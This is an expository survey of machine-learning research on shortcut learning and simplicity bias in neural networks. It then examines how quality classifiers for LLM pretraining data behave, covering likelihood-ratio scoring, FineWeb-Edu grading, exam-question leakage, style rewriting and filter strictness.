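A learner limited to one feature would choose the background, which beats shape by three points in training. A neural network can use both. The rule with the fewest training errors relies mainly on shape and uses the background as backup, and it does as well as shape alone when the background becomes uninformative. If a network relies on the background instead, something other than lower training error must explain why.

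The last column shows that even the best rule drops to 84% on images with the wrong background, so a lower score on those images doesn't prove that a model has failed to learn the shape.

### Simple features come first

The missing cause is that gradient descent tends to find simple features before complex ones, and the simple ones can then prevent the others from developing. Researchers call this tendency *simplicity bias*. Many had regarded it as a benefit, since it might explain why large networks do well on new data instead of memorising their training examples.

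Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measured a feature's simplicity by how few straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes using that feature. In one of their datasets, each example had 50 coordinates, any one of which was enough to predict the label perfectly. The first coordinate was positive for one class and negative for the other, so a single cut separated them. Along each of the other 49, the classes alternated in five bands, which take four cuts to separate.

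To find out which coordinates a trained network used, the researchers replaced a coordinate's values with those from other randomly chosen examples. Performance fell to the level of guessing when they did this to the simple coordinate, but stayed perfect when they did it to all 49 others at once. The networks had the capacity to learn five-band features, which gradient descent normally picks up quickly, but they did not use them when the simple coordinate was present.

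In a second version, the simple coordinate carried no information for 10% of the examples, so it could give at most 95% accuracy, while each of the other coordinates could still give 100%. The networks still relied on the simple coordinate. This result goes further than the cow example, because the networks used a feature that was less accurate even on new data from the same source.

Shah and colleagues found the same reliance in images. They placed a handwritten digit above a small photograph, always pairing a zero with a car and a one with a truck. Networks trained on 50,000 of these pairs used only the digit. Two standard ways to make networks more reliable are combining several networks and training on inputs altered slightly to cause errors, but neither solved the problem on these datasets.

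The features in these datasets are easy to identify, which is rarely true of natural images. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) noted that the field had no general definition of a feature and gave a rigorous account for networks with one hidden layer. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) extended the digit-and-photograph test to ten classes and again found that the network relied mainly on the digits. It also reported some evidence of a more extreme effect: when simple features are enough to classify the training set perfectly, the network loses the beginnings of other features that were present at its random initialization.

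### A theorem about one small network

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved that training can favor a shortcut in this way under specified conditions. In their model, each example is a list of *d* numbers, each +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they are the same. This rule, *exclusive-or* (XOR), is the intended feature, and neither number helps to predict the label without the other. The third number is the shortcut, which equals the label except in a share λ of the examples. The remaining numbers are noise.

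The network has one hidden layer. Each unit in that layer computes a weighted sum of the inputs and passes the sum on if it is positive. The network then averages the units' weighted outputs. Training uses *stochastic gradient descent* (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a batch of examples at each step. Each batch contains new examples, so the network cannot improve its score by memorising them.

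The theorem mainly requires λ to be much smaller than 1/log *d*, so that exceptions to the shortcut become vanishingly rare as the number of inputs grows. It also requires small initial weights and large batches, and limits the learning rate (the size of each training step) and the number of units. Under these conditions, LaBonte and Muthukumar consider a network trained for about as many steps as it would need to learn XOR if there were no shortcut. As *d* grows, its accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the shortcut agrees with the label and 0% where it disagrees.

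The proof follows the weights through training:

1. In a very short first phase, each unit's weight on the shortcut takes the same sign as the unit's weight in the final output.
2. The shortcut weights then grow exponentially. The XOR weights also grow in proportion to their size, but they have a much smaller starting push, by a factor of about √*d*. With 10,000 inputs, the factor is 100.
3. The network becomes confident and correct on the examples that fit the shortcut, which are nearly all of them. Examples that a network already classifies confidently contribute little to the gradient, so the XOR weights almost stop growing.

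In the third phase, each exception still produces a large error that pushes the network away from the shortcut, but the condition on λ makes exceptions too rare to reverse the shortcut's growth.

If λ stays constant as *d* grows, the push from the exceptions can prevail. LaBonte and Muthukumar simulated this with 100 inputs. When 10% of the examples were exceptions, the shortcut weights kept growing and the XOR weights stayed small. At higher values of λ, the shortcut weights rose and then shrank, and several units learned XOR at around step 500. The network still kept the shortcut, with some units specialising in XOR and others in the shortcut.

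They have no full proof for a constant λ, but they do analyse an idealised single unit. Its XOR weight starts at a small value *w* and overtakes the shortcut weight after a time of about

log(√γ / *w*) / (2λ(1 − λ)γ), where γ = log((1 − λ)/λ).

Time here means the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. With *w* = 0.001, the formula gives a time of about 27 if the shortcut is right in 95% of examples, 84 at 99%, and 570 at 99.9%. A stronger correlation therefore delays the intended feature, and a network whose training ends before the crossing will depend on the shortcut. By analogy, a network trained on the cow photographs should eventually learn the shape if it keeps seeing new cows on sand.

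### Waterbirds

A large network can memorise the limited number of exceptions in a fixed dataset. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built a dataset in which this happens, *Waterbirds*, for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They pasted birds cut from photographs onto pictures of land or water, putting 95% of waterbirds on water and 95% of landbirds on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

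The two kinds of bird and two kinds of background make four groups. *Worst-group accuracy* is the accuracy on whichever group the model classifies least accurately. Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network, ResNet-50, until it classified every training image correctly, including the 56. On new images, its average accuracy was 97.3%, but its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%. Although the network classified the rare groups perfectly in training, it had not learned a rule that worked for new members of those groups. Further training would have done little to correct this, because images that the network already classifies confidently have little effect on the gradient.

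Network size also affects error on the worst group. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) compared models too small to fit all the training images with *overparameterised* models, which have more than enough parameters to do so. On Waterbirds, the best small model misclassified 17.7% of its worst group in training and 26.6% in testing. The overparameterised models made no training errors, but their worst-group test error was at least 42.4%. Average error fell as size increased, so a developer who looked only at the average would have chosen a model that did worse on the rare groups.

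These results from 2019 and 2020 don't establish that larger networks always depend more on shortcuts. Training settings can also affect how much a network depends on them, even with the same data and architecture. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) varied the learning rate. Across several datasets with planted shortcuts and several types of network, higher rates gave better accuracy on tests in which the shortcut no longer predicted the label. The gain also appeared in a more modern transformer trained on Waterbirds.

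Barsbey and colleagues trace the effect to confident mistakes. All their networks learned the shortcut first, but high learning rates quickly made the outputs more extreme. Suppose the shortcut fails in 5% of examples, and the network favours whichever class the shortcut indicates by a margin of 1 in its raw outputs. Under the usual loss, these exceptions contribute about 18% of the total. If the margin is 5, they contribute more than 97%, because the loss on the other examples is close to zero. The gradient then mostly reflects the exceptions, as though the developers had given them extra weight. The researchers found that the exceptions' peak share of the loss during training correlated very strongly with later accuracy, but they say a full explanation is still lacking.

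Planting a feature lets experimenters establish cause. They control how often the background matches the bird, so if they change that frequency and keep the birds the same, they can attribute any difference in the model's behaviour to the change. Sagawa and colleagues chose a frequency of 95%, and Barsbey and colleagues used between 90% and 97.5%, but these figures are not estimates of how often such an easy and reliable cue occurs in unaltered data. Barsbey and colleagues describe measuring such correlations in natural datasets as an open problem. Researchers have instead found shortcuts in natural datasets by examining trained models.

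### Datasets stitched together from separate collections

Misleading correlations can arise even if every contributor collects data carefully. A *generalist robot policy* is a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements of a robot arm. Developers often train such policies on Open X-Embodiment, a pool of more than a million recorded episodes from many separate collections. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) examined 27 of these collections and found little visual variety within each one and almost no overlap between them. When they told three policies trained on the pool to put a spoon on a towel, all three consistently picked up a can of Coke instead, which is a task from a different collection.

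Xing and colleagues explain how pooling datasets can create a misleading feature. Suppose one laboratory films its tasks from the left, and another films different tasks from the right. The viewpoint gives no information about the task within either collection, but it does in the combined data, because it identifies the laboratory and so narrows down the possible tasks.

They measure the link by *normalised mutual information*, which is 0 if the viewpoint gives no information about the task and 1 if each determines the other. For two collections of equal size that share no viewpoints or tasks, it equals

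4 / (*C* + 4),

where *C* adds up the variety (the entropy, in bits) of viewpoints and tasks within each collection. With one viewpoint and one task per collection, *C* is 0 and the link is perfect. With four equally common viewpoints and four equally common tasks in each, *C* is 8 and the link falls to one third. The viewpoint still identifies the laboratory with certainty, but this now only narrows eight tasks down to four. The link disappears entirely if both collections contain the same viewpoints and tasks in the same proportions.

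The researchers then planted such a link in a simulator. They trained three policies on two collections, each with its own range of camera positions and its own object positions. One of the policies had already been trained extensively on robot data. In the tests, the camera positions from one collection were paired with the object positions from the other. All three policies went from no successes to some as the researchers varied the camera positions more within each collection or moved the collections closer together. Varying the object positions helped the two policies that received written instructions but not the one that used images alone.

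When the researchers raised the number of viewpoints from two to ten but gave each task its own, one policy's success rate on swapped pairings of task and viewpoint dropped to zero. The extra viewpoints had divided the data into ten isolated pieces.

They also tested a physical arm with two cameras and two objects, where each object was filmed by only one camera in training. When the pairings were swapped, the policy succeeded in 20% of trials and often did the task associated with the camera in training instead of the one in the instruction. Adding demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both cameras, raised success to 75%, and the policy stopped doing the wrong task. Adding artificially generated images from the missing viewpoints instead raised success to 55%.

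This experiment supports the proposed cause well, because the new data only connected the two collections and left the original demonstrations unchanged. But the experiment was small, and Xing and colleagues did not identify the shortcuts that policies trained on the full pool use.

### Choosing a subset of the data

Developers who discard part of a dataset can also unknowingly change a planted correlation. Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, using ten datasets with known misleading features. They scored every example for difficulty in five ways, kept a fraction of the examples according to the score and trained a new model on those. One score measures how far a first model's predicted probabilities are from the correct label.

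They used this score to keep 40% of the images in Waterbirds. Training on the hardest 40% gave a worst-group accuracy of 74.6%, compared with 58.2% for a random 40% and 30.2% for the easiest 40%. Images that fit the shortcut are easy for a model that has learned it, so keeping the easy images discards most of the exceptions. A subset chosen using knowledge of the backgrounds to balance the four groups as far as possible gave 83.3%.

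Keeping hard examples isn't a general solution. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits in which hair colour correlates with gender, models trained on the hardest 40% of images scored 38.3%, while those trained on the easiest 40% scored 79.0%. Very small subsets of hard examples also did badly on Waterbirds, even though they had the weakest correlation between bird and background. Dharmasiri and colleagues tested whether difficulty itself was responsible by fixing the number of images from each group. Choosing the hardest images within each group still gave results similar to or worse than choosing at random. Difficult examples include mislabelled and highly unusual ones, from which a model learns little.

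When the subsets were very small, choosing the easiest examples created a less visible problem. On nearly all the datasets, it gave better average accuracy than choosing the hardest ones, but worst-group accuracy was well below that of a random subset. Most earlier studies had used average accuracy as the proxy for judging such methods.

### Remedies and the labels they need

The most direct remedy changes what training minimises. *Group distributionally robust optimisation* (group DRO) computes the average loss for each group and minimises the largest of these averages instead of the average over all examples. This requires every training image to be labelled with the misleading feature, here the background, as well as the bird.

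Sagawa and colleagues found that group DRO often fails if the network can fit every training example, because the loss then approaches zero in every group, leaving no worst group to improve. On CelebA it made no difference under standard settings. It worked when they also prevented a perfect fit, either by penalising large weights or by stopping training early. With early stopping, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds reached 86.0%, though average accuracy was about four points lower than with standard training. Early stopping without group DRO gave a worst-group accuracy of only 6.7%, because ordinary training fits the common groups first. Limiting the fit therefore helps only if the training objective also gives enough weight to the rare groups.

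Other methods try to find the exceptions without labels. *Just Train Twice* trains an ordinary model, then trains again with extra weight on the examples the first model got wrong. It assumes the first model has learned the shortcut but not the intended feature, so its errors identify the exceptions. *Deep Feature Reweighting* keeps the network's features and retrains only the last layer, which combines them into an answer. *Automatic Feature Reweighting* also retrains the last layer, with more weight on examples the first model did poorly on.

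The XOR results help explain when retraining the last layer can work. With enough exceptions to the shortcut, the simulated network had separate units for XOR and for the shortcut, and a new last layer could favour the XOR units. Under the theorem's conditions, the XOR weights hardly develop, so a retrained last layer would have almost no XOR feature to use.

Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, compared many such methods with and without group labels. They also proposed their own method, MARLA, which corrects the last layer only along the few directions where the first model's errors concentrate. The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. The comparison figure is for ordinary training in the same study. For the balanced subset, this is training on a random subset of equal size.

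| Remedy | Use of background labels | Ordinary training | With remedy | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO with early stopping | Training | 60.0% | 86.0% | Sagawa and colleagues |
| Balanced 40% subset | Choosing the data | 58.2% | 83.3% | Dharmasiri and colleagues |
| Just Train Twice | None | 69.1% | 71.2% | Gourabathina and colleagues |
| Just Train Twice | Tuning | 69.1% | 86.7% | Gourabathina and colleagues |
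| Deep Feature Reweighting | None | 69.1% | 89.0% | Gourabathina and colleagues |
| Automatic Feature Reweighting | Tuning | 69.1% | 90.4% | Gourabathina and colleagues |
| MARLA | None | 69.1% | 90.1% | Gourabathina and colleagues |

The two rows for Just Train Twice show that the method depends on labels. It doesn't use them in training, but its developers used them on a separate set of images to choose settings and decide when to stop. Without labels for these choices, the method lost nearly all of its advantage. On CelebA, it scored 81.1% with labels and 48.3% without them, which is worse than the 57.6% from ordinary training. The figures with labels come from earlier publications, so differences in implementation may explain part of the gap.

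MARLA and Deep Feature Reweighting did well on Waterbirds without background labels, though the result for MARLA comes from its own developers. Waterbirds may also be a favourable case, since Deep Feature Reweighting reached only 73.7% on CelebA under the same conditions. MARLA likewise cannot supply a feature that the original network failed to learn.

Labels help only with the features that somebody thought to label. Gourabathina and colleagues prove that any population divided into groups has at least one group for which one of two things is true when group DRO omits it: either ordinary training was already optimal for the remaining groups, or some optimal solution for them does worse on the omitted group than ordinary training does. The proof doesn't imply that every omitted group suffers. In records of heart patients from several countries, where nobody had planted a feature, ordinary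 training reached a worst-group accuracy of 93.3%. Without group labels, Just Train Twice reached 67.2% and Automatic Feature Reweighting reached 52.7%.

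## Experiments on what a text-quality score responds to

Researchers who study text filters start from the score and try to find out which properties of a page raise it, because a web crawl has no misleading feature planted by the experimenter. They train models on pages that score differently, or alter pages and score them again.

### How a filter is built

The most common kind of filter uses an *embedding* model to turn each page into a list of numbers. A classifier uses these numbers to score how likely the page is to come from a trusted reference set, and developers discard pages that score below a cut-off. One reference set, OpenOrca, is a collection of instructions with answers written by language models. Nobody grades the pages, so the reference set defines quality by example. The filter behind DCLM, a widely used training dataset, works the same way but uses a faster text classifier.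 Its reference set combines artificially generated instructions with popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms.

The second kind of filter is trained to predict an LLM's grades. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes the best-known example, FineWeb-Edu. Its developers had Llama 3 (70 billion parameters) grade 460,000 random web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. They trained a simple regression on 410,000 of these grades, using embeddings from an existing model that they left unchanged. On the other 50,000 pages, with a cut-off of 3, the regression scored 82% on a measure that penalises both missed and wrongly accepted pages. This test treated Llama's grades as correct, so the 82% measures how well the regression reproduces those grades, not whether they are accurate.

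The developers rounded the scores to whole numbers and kept pages that scored at least 3. According to *GneissWeb* (2025), this cut-off keeps 1.3 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens, while a cut-off of 2 would keep 5.4 trillion.

The grading instructions, which Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz reprint, award up to five points, one at a time. A page earns the first point for some basic information on an educational topic. The third point requires coherent text that introduces concepts from the school curriculum, and the fourth requires a "clear and consistent writing style". No point depends on whether the information is correct. The LLM therefore grades pages partly on presentation, and a classifier that rewards presentation is to some extent applying the instructions' criteria.

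Some filters combine the two kinds. *MiniCPM4* (2025) describes a classifier whose reference set includes instruction data, textbook-style material, and pages that an LLM graded above 4. The choice between the two kinds may not matter much for benchmark scores. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) adapted both the DCLM and the FineWeb-Edu classifier to other languages and found only modest differences between the models trained on their selections. The two filters could still select different pages.

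### What an ideal classifier ranks by

For a filter with a reference set, one can work out what the score would measure if the classifier were perfect. Let p_HQ be how common a given kind of document is in the reference set ("high quality") and p_LQ how common it is in the crawl ("low quality"). The classifier trains on equal samples of both, so among training documents of this kind, the share that comes from the reference set is

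p_HQ / (p_HQ + p_LQ).

A perfect classifier gives this share as its score. Dividing the numerator and denominator by p_LQ turns it into *r*/(1 + *r*), where *r* = p_HQ/p_LQ is the *likelihood ratio*. The score rises with *r*, so ranking pages by score is the same as ranking them by how much more common they are in the reference set than in the crawl. Unequal sample sizes would change the scores but not the order.

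Two documents show how this differs from resembling the reference set:

| Document | p_HQ | p_LQ | Likelihood ratio | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.01 | 2 | 0.67 |
| B | 0.008 | 0.001 | 8 | 0.89 |

Document A is two and a half times as common as document B in the reference set, but B scores higher because it is only a tenth as common as A in the crawl. Both pass a cut-off of 0.5, but a cut-off of 0.8 discards every copy of A, the more typical reference document, and keeps only B.

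The likelihood ratio also responds to any difference between the two collections, whether or not it relates to quality. Suppose 90% of reference pages have an encyclopaedic tone, compared with 15% of the crawl, and 90% are accurate, compared with 30% of the crawl. If tone and accuracy are independent within each collection, their ratios multiply. An inaccurate page with an encyclopaedic tone has a ratio of (0.90/0.15) × (0.10/0.70) = 0.86 and scores 0.46. An accurate page without that tone has a ratio of (0.10/0.85) × (0.90/0.30) = 0.35 and scores 0.26.

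The networks in the planted-feature experiments relied on shortcuts because of how gradient descent works. Here, even a flawless classifier gives more weight to tone than to accuracy, because it is trained only to separate the two collections, and tone separates them better.

### Better benchmark results, worse fit to the reference set

Nait Saada and colleagues, who set out this likelihood-ratio account, tested its implications. Their paper first appeared in October 2025 as *The Data-Quality Illusion* and had its present title, *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, by its June 2026 revision.

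In one experiment, researchers trained models with 350 million parameters on the top-scoring fraction of the RedPajama-V2 crawl and varied the size of that fraction. Accuracy on ARC-Easy, a benchmark of school science questions, mostly rose as the selection became stricter, but loss on the reference set fell at first and then rose. If the filter helped by making the training data more like the reference set, stricter selection should have improved both.

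To explain the U-shape, the researchers ranked the reference documents with the same classifier and split them into ten groups. Stricter filtering brought the selected pages closer only to the top-scoring groups. A model trained on such a selection gets worse at predicting the other groups, which make up most of the reference set.

They also compared the filter with *importance sampling*, which picks crawl pages to match the make-up of the reference set. With OpenOrca as the reference set, importance sampling gave models that predicted OpenOrca well, but the filter gave better benchmark results. When the reference set was ARC-Easy questions, importance sampling also did better on ARC-Easy. Imitating the reference set closely therefore helps when that set is itself the goal, but curated collections like OpenOrca are only proxies for the goal.

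Nait Saada and colleagues conclude, fairly favourably, that the filter works mainly by removing bad pages, and that it also implicitly filters the reference set, favouring the reference documents least like ordinary web text. They recommend using a small trusted collection to train a filter rather than the model itself, because such collections lack variety.

One of their experiments supports this less well than it seems to. They tested whether filtered pages could beat a reference set large enough to train on. To build that set, they took the top 20% of the crawl according to an OpenOrca classifier. They then used it to train a second classifier and kept the top 1% by the new score. A model trained on the large reference set reached 50.1% accuracy, and one trained on the final 1% reached 53.8%. But the large reference set was itself a loosely filtered crawl, so the comparison is partly between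 strict and loose filtering and provides little evidence about text that people have carefully edited.

The benchmark gains are well supported. *The FineWeb Datasets* compares models with 1.7 billion parameters, each trained on 350 billion tokens from either the full collection or the filtered educational one, FineWeb-Edu. Filtering raised the score on MMLU, a test of knowledge across many subjects, from 33% to 37%, and on ARC from 46% to 57%. Su, Kong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Nemotron-CC* that FineWeb-Edu and DCLM achieved their gains by removing 90% of the data, which leaves too little for the longest training runs.

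#### A test of quality that the score fails

If a score measured general quality, one might expect training on high-scoring pages to help a model with low-scoring pages too. Based on this expectation, Nait Saada and colleagues define dataset A as better *data-conditioned* than dataset B if, after the same amount of training, a model trained on A predicts B better than a model trained on B does. This could never happen with unlimited data and perfect training, because no dataset would prepare a model for B better than B itself. Real training is limited, so a model can sometimes learn the same patterns faster from cleaner data.

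The first check of the definition used deliberately damaged data. Each dataset had the tokens shuffled in a different share of its documents, so that everybody would agree which datasets were worse. On a given dataset, models trained on less shuffled data mostly did better than models trained on that dataset. The main exception was models trained on data with no shuffling, which had no practice with shuffled text.

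The quality score produced no such ordering. Nait Saada and colleagues divided the crawl into separate bands by OpenOrca score. Models trained on middle bands predicted the bottom 30% of pages better than models trained on those pages did, and the same was true for the top 5%. The researchers suggest that the middle bands may contain more varied text.

They conclude that one should regard the score only as a way to align training data with benchmarks. The test alone doesn't support a claim that strong, because data-conditioning measures how well a model predicts text, and a developer may accept worse prediction of web pages in exchange for a model that answers questions. The test does show, at least for small models and this reference set, that the score doesn't place pages on a single scale of usefulness for every purpose.

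### Length, exam questions and school subjects

Nait Saada and colleagues also found that the classifier scored shorter documents higher, because OpenOrca documents are shorter than ordinary crawl pages. The effect disappeared only when the classifier's two training samples matched in length. A classifier trained with KnowledgePile as its reference set, instead of OpenOrca, did not show it.

Changing the reference set also changed which benchmarks improved, and no reference set was best on all of them. Even when the researchers used a benchmark's own questions as the reference set, the highest-scoring pages were not always those with embeddings closest to the questions.

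Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) tested in *Gaperon* whether filters favour text that looks like an exam. They wrote out 35 questions from three benchmarks as separate documents, each with its answer, and mixed them with 99,965 pages from FineWeb. They then ranked all 100,000 documents with four classifiers. The DCLM classifier placed every question from MMLU and from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, in its top 5%. FineWeb-Edu's classifier also ranked them high, though less consistently.

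Godey and colleagues' own classifier, the fourth, did not push the questions up much. It imitates an LLM that judged pages on accuracy, clarity, coherence, grammar, depth and general usefulness, with no mention of education. Godey and colleagues attribute the difference to the training data. DCLM's reference set is full of short questions followed by direct answers, and FineWeb-Edu's grading instructions give credit for exercises with solutions. The experiment can't establish that this is the cause, because it used only 35 questions and the four classifiers differ in several ways, but the likelihood-ratio account does predict the result for DCLM.

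A worked mathematics problem may well be good training material, so a high score for one isn't necessarily a mistake. But the problem may come from a benchmark that developers later use to judge the model. If the filter keeps only the top 5% of crawled pages and a leaked question is among them, that question becomes about 20 times as common in the training data. Part of the filter's apparent benefit could then come from leaked answers.

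Godey and colleagues trained full-size models on pages chosen by their own classifier. These models scored lower on benchmarks than comparable models, but an LLM judge preferred the text they wrote. The researchers don't attribute the gap to filtering alone, because they also made other unusual training choices, though they doubt those played a major role. The judge's preference is also only a proxy for text quality, but the results are consistent with two plausible definitions of good text leading to models with different strengths.

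The educational filter also changes the mix of topics in the data. *The FineWeb Datasets* compared 50,000 pages from before and after filtering and found that the filtered pages had far more about education, history and politics, and less about business, law, entertainment and travel. Models trained on the filtered pages were better at predicting Wikipedia, academic papers and program code, but worse at predicting Reddit, Twitter and general web text. This shift would suit a model for schoolwork but might hurt one for small businesses.

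### Rewriting pages in the style of Wikipedia

The comparisons so far are between different pages, which differ in many ways at once. The rewriting experiment by Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, mentioned earlier, avoids this problem as far as possible by changing only the presentation. Their 100,000 pages were a random sample of FineWeb. The LLM that rewrote them, Qwen 2.5 72B, was also told to add nothing new and stay within 10% of the original length. The three classifiers were FineWeb-Edu's and two from the Nemotron-CC project.

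| Classifier | Mean score, original | Mean score, rewritten | Newly admitted at a cut-off of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| NemoCurator Mixtral | 1.17 | 1.60 | over 7% |
| NemoCurator Nemotron | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

The last column gives the share of rewritten pages that passed although their originals had scored 2 or less. For FineWeb-Edu, the paper's abstract gives about 7%, but its detailed results give 6%, with over 7% for NemoCurator Mixtral, so 6% is the safer figure to use.

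Six per cent is a lot, because FineWeb-Edu normally keeps only about 9% of FineWeb's tokens at the same cut-off. If pages and tokens are comparable, rewriting would let in roughly two-thirds as many pages as the filter already keeps. The percentages for rewriting count only pages that rose past the cut-off, and some may have fallen below it.

FineWeb-Edu's classifier had the smallest average increase but did worst at a cut-off of 4, where it let through about 1% of the rewritten pages. A filter's results depend on how scores change near its cut-off, and the average doesn't show this.

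The effect of rewriting on the score varies widely across the published examples. A lesson on binary code scored 4.17 before rewriting and 4.15 after. A customer's description of a cup of tea with chocolate chips in it rose from 0.52 to 2.76, which rounds to 3 and would pass FineWeb-Edu's filter. The rewritten version has a heading and refers to the customer as "a user", but it adds no educational content. An invitation to reply to a haiku rose from −0.04 to 1.79.

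The researchers repeated the comparison for FineWeb-Edu with 20,000 pages from each of 26 subject areas, and the rewritten versions scored higher on average in every area. In books and literature, about three-quarters of the rewritten pages scored close to or above the median of the originals. Science pages scored among the highest before rewriting.

The experiment gives strong evidence that presentation changes the score. It doesn't show that the classifiers respond to Wikipedia's style in particular, because it included no other style. Any tidy rewriting by an LLM might raise the scores as much. The three classifiers also aren't independent tests, since they all use the same embedding model.

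#### Where the generous scores come from

The small classifier might have failed to learn the LLM's grades accurately, or the grades themselves might be too high. To find out, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had master's students grade 100 documents using the LLM's instructions, with three students grading each document. The students' grades averaged 0.77 points lower than the LLM's. The researchers conclude that much of the weakness comes from the LLM's grading, which the small classifier learned to reproduce.

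The 0.77 figure comes from an unrepresentative sample, so it doesn't estimate how inflated the grades are on ordinary web pages. The researchers chose documents whose classifier scores had changed most after rewriting, and sampled them evenly across the LLM's grades. High grades are rare on the web, so an even sample contains unusually many of them. Some of these will be high only by luck, which is the regressional failure described at the start.

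A simple calculation shows roughly how large this effect could be. Suppose that ordinary pages average 1.2, and that 70% of any difference from this average reflects the page while the rest is noise in the LLM's grading. A sample spread evenly from 0 to 5 has an average LLM grade of 2.5. Unbiased human graders would give it an average of 1.2 + 0.7 × 1.3 = 2.11, which is 0.39 lower, even though the LLM isn't too generous overall. The real gap is larger, so the students' grades suggest some inflation, but the selection of documents could account for a good part of the gap.

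### Whether rewriting makes a page more useful

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz infer that restyling lets low-quality content into the training data. This assumes that a rewritten page is as poor as its original. They trained no language models on either version, so their experiment measures the quality score but not whether rewriting made the pages more useful for training. If it did, a higher score would be correct.

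Other researchers rewrite web text to improve its quality. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) had a model rewrite crawled pages in clear, well-structured English like Wikipedia's. *Synthetic Rewriting as a Quality Multiplier* (2026) reviews two earlier projects, WRAP and REWIRE, that reported gains from mixing rewritten web pages with original ones. One of WRAP's rewriting styles resembled Wikipedia, and REWIRE rewrote pages that filters would have discarded.

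The most direct evidence comes from Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* They trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens and averaged the results over 12 benchmarks. Models trained on pages with a FineWeb-Edu score of 4 or 5 averaged 11.82. When half the training data was Wikipedia-style rewrites of such pages, the average rose to 13.14. Repeated runs of other mixtures varied by less than half a point, so the 1.32-point gain is unlikely to be due to chance.

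This gain is modest compared with the alternatives. The DCLM dataset, with no rewriting, reached 13.77, and rewriting the same high-scoring pages as mathematics problems reached 15.31. About half of the gain from the Wikipedia style came from a single reading-comprehension benchmark. Niklaus and colleagues warn against confusing generally better training data with data whose format happens to match the benchmarks. The test of whether the score still tracks usefulness therefore relies on benchmark results, which are another proxy and may also depend on presentation.

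The classifier also already rated the pages in this experiment among the best, whereas the concern is about poor pages that rise past the cut-off. Niklaus and colleagues did rewrite pages with scores of 0 or 1, but in other styles. Unaltered, these pages gave an average of 8.83. When rewritten as tutorials and mixed half and half with high-scoring originals, they gave 12.99, better than the 11.82 from high-scoring pages alone. When rewritten as lists of questions and answers, they gave 14.39, almost as good as the 14.45 from high-scoring pages treated the same way.

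Low-scoring pages can therefore provide useful training text after rewriting. It is less clear how much of the benefit comes from the rewriting, because mixing high-scoring pages with more varied material might help by itself, and no run in the comparison mixed high-scoring pages with unaltered low-scoring ones. The tutorials reached only 9.63 when the other half of the data was also low-scoring. The question-and-answer instructions also let the model infer what readers would want to know, so it could add content that Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had forbidden.

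These results weaken the inference that every page admitted after restyling is a filtering error. They don't justify the score of the rewritten cup-of-tea text, which contains no more about any school subject than the original. To settle the general question, researchers would have to train one model on pages that score 3 as written and another on pages that reach 3 only after restyling. If the second model did clearly worse, the classifier's scores would depend too much on style.

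## Experiments on how strictly to filter training text

After choosing a quality score, a developer must decide how much of the crawl to discard. A higher cut-off changes the mix of pages and leaves fewer of them, and either effect can make the model worse. Some researchers keep the amount of training text constant by drawing on more of the crawl when the filter is stricter. If the model then gets worse, the cause must be which pages the filter selected. Others filter a pool of fixed size, so a worse model could also be the result of having less text.

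### The same amount of text at every setting

*An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (Gao, 2021) tested the common assumption among developers that discarding more of a web crawl always improves the remaining text. It seems to be the first paper to explicitly describe data filtering in terms of Goodhart's law. Its classifier, which resembled the one OpenAI had used for GPT-3, learned to distinguish ordinary crawl pages from OpenWebText2, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to.

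This filter draws a random threshold for each page instead of using a fixed cut-off, and a setting called α controls how strict the thresholds tend to be. With the usual software for the random draw, the filter keeps a page with score *s* with probability (2 − *s*)^(−α). At α = 1, it keeps 91% of pages that score 0.9 and 50% of pages that score 0. At α = 8, those shares fall to 47% and 0.4%.

Gao made six training sets of 40 GB each, using filter settings that discarded between 41% and 93% of the documents. OpenAI had discarded about 98.7% for GPT-3. Gao then trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on these sets and evaluated them on 13 tests. Average accuracy rose at first and then fell as the filter became stricter. Several tests showed no clear trend, because the models did little better than chance or the results were too noisy. On most of the others, scores rose and then fell, peaking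 at different settings, and the strictest setting was almost never the best. The error margins account for the choice of test questions but not for chance differences between training runs, so the exact position of each peak is uncertain.

In a second experiment, Gao looked for the cause in the filtered text. He trained another classifier to distinguish books from OpenWebText and applied it to the filtered sets. The share of book-like text stayed roughly level until the filter was discarding about 60% of the crawl, then dropped sharply. Text resembling medical abstracts followed a similar pattern but dropped earlier. As the filter became stricter, each drop came before a fall in accuracy on a related test, which was LAMBADA for books (predicting the last word of passages from novels) and PubmedQA for medical research.

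If the filter had favoured good writing in general, book-like text should have become more common, since junk pages look nothing like books. However, some decline in book-like text was likely even if the filter kept plenty of good prose. The second classifier measured how much a page resembled books rather than OpenWebText, and the filter selected pages that resembled a dataset closely related to OpenWebText. The matching declines on the two tests are better evidence that the models lost something useful.

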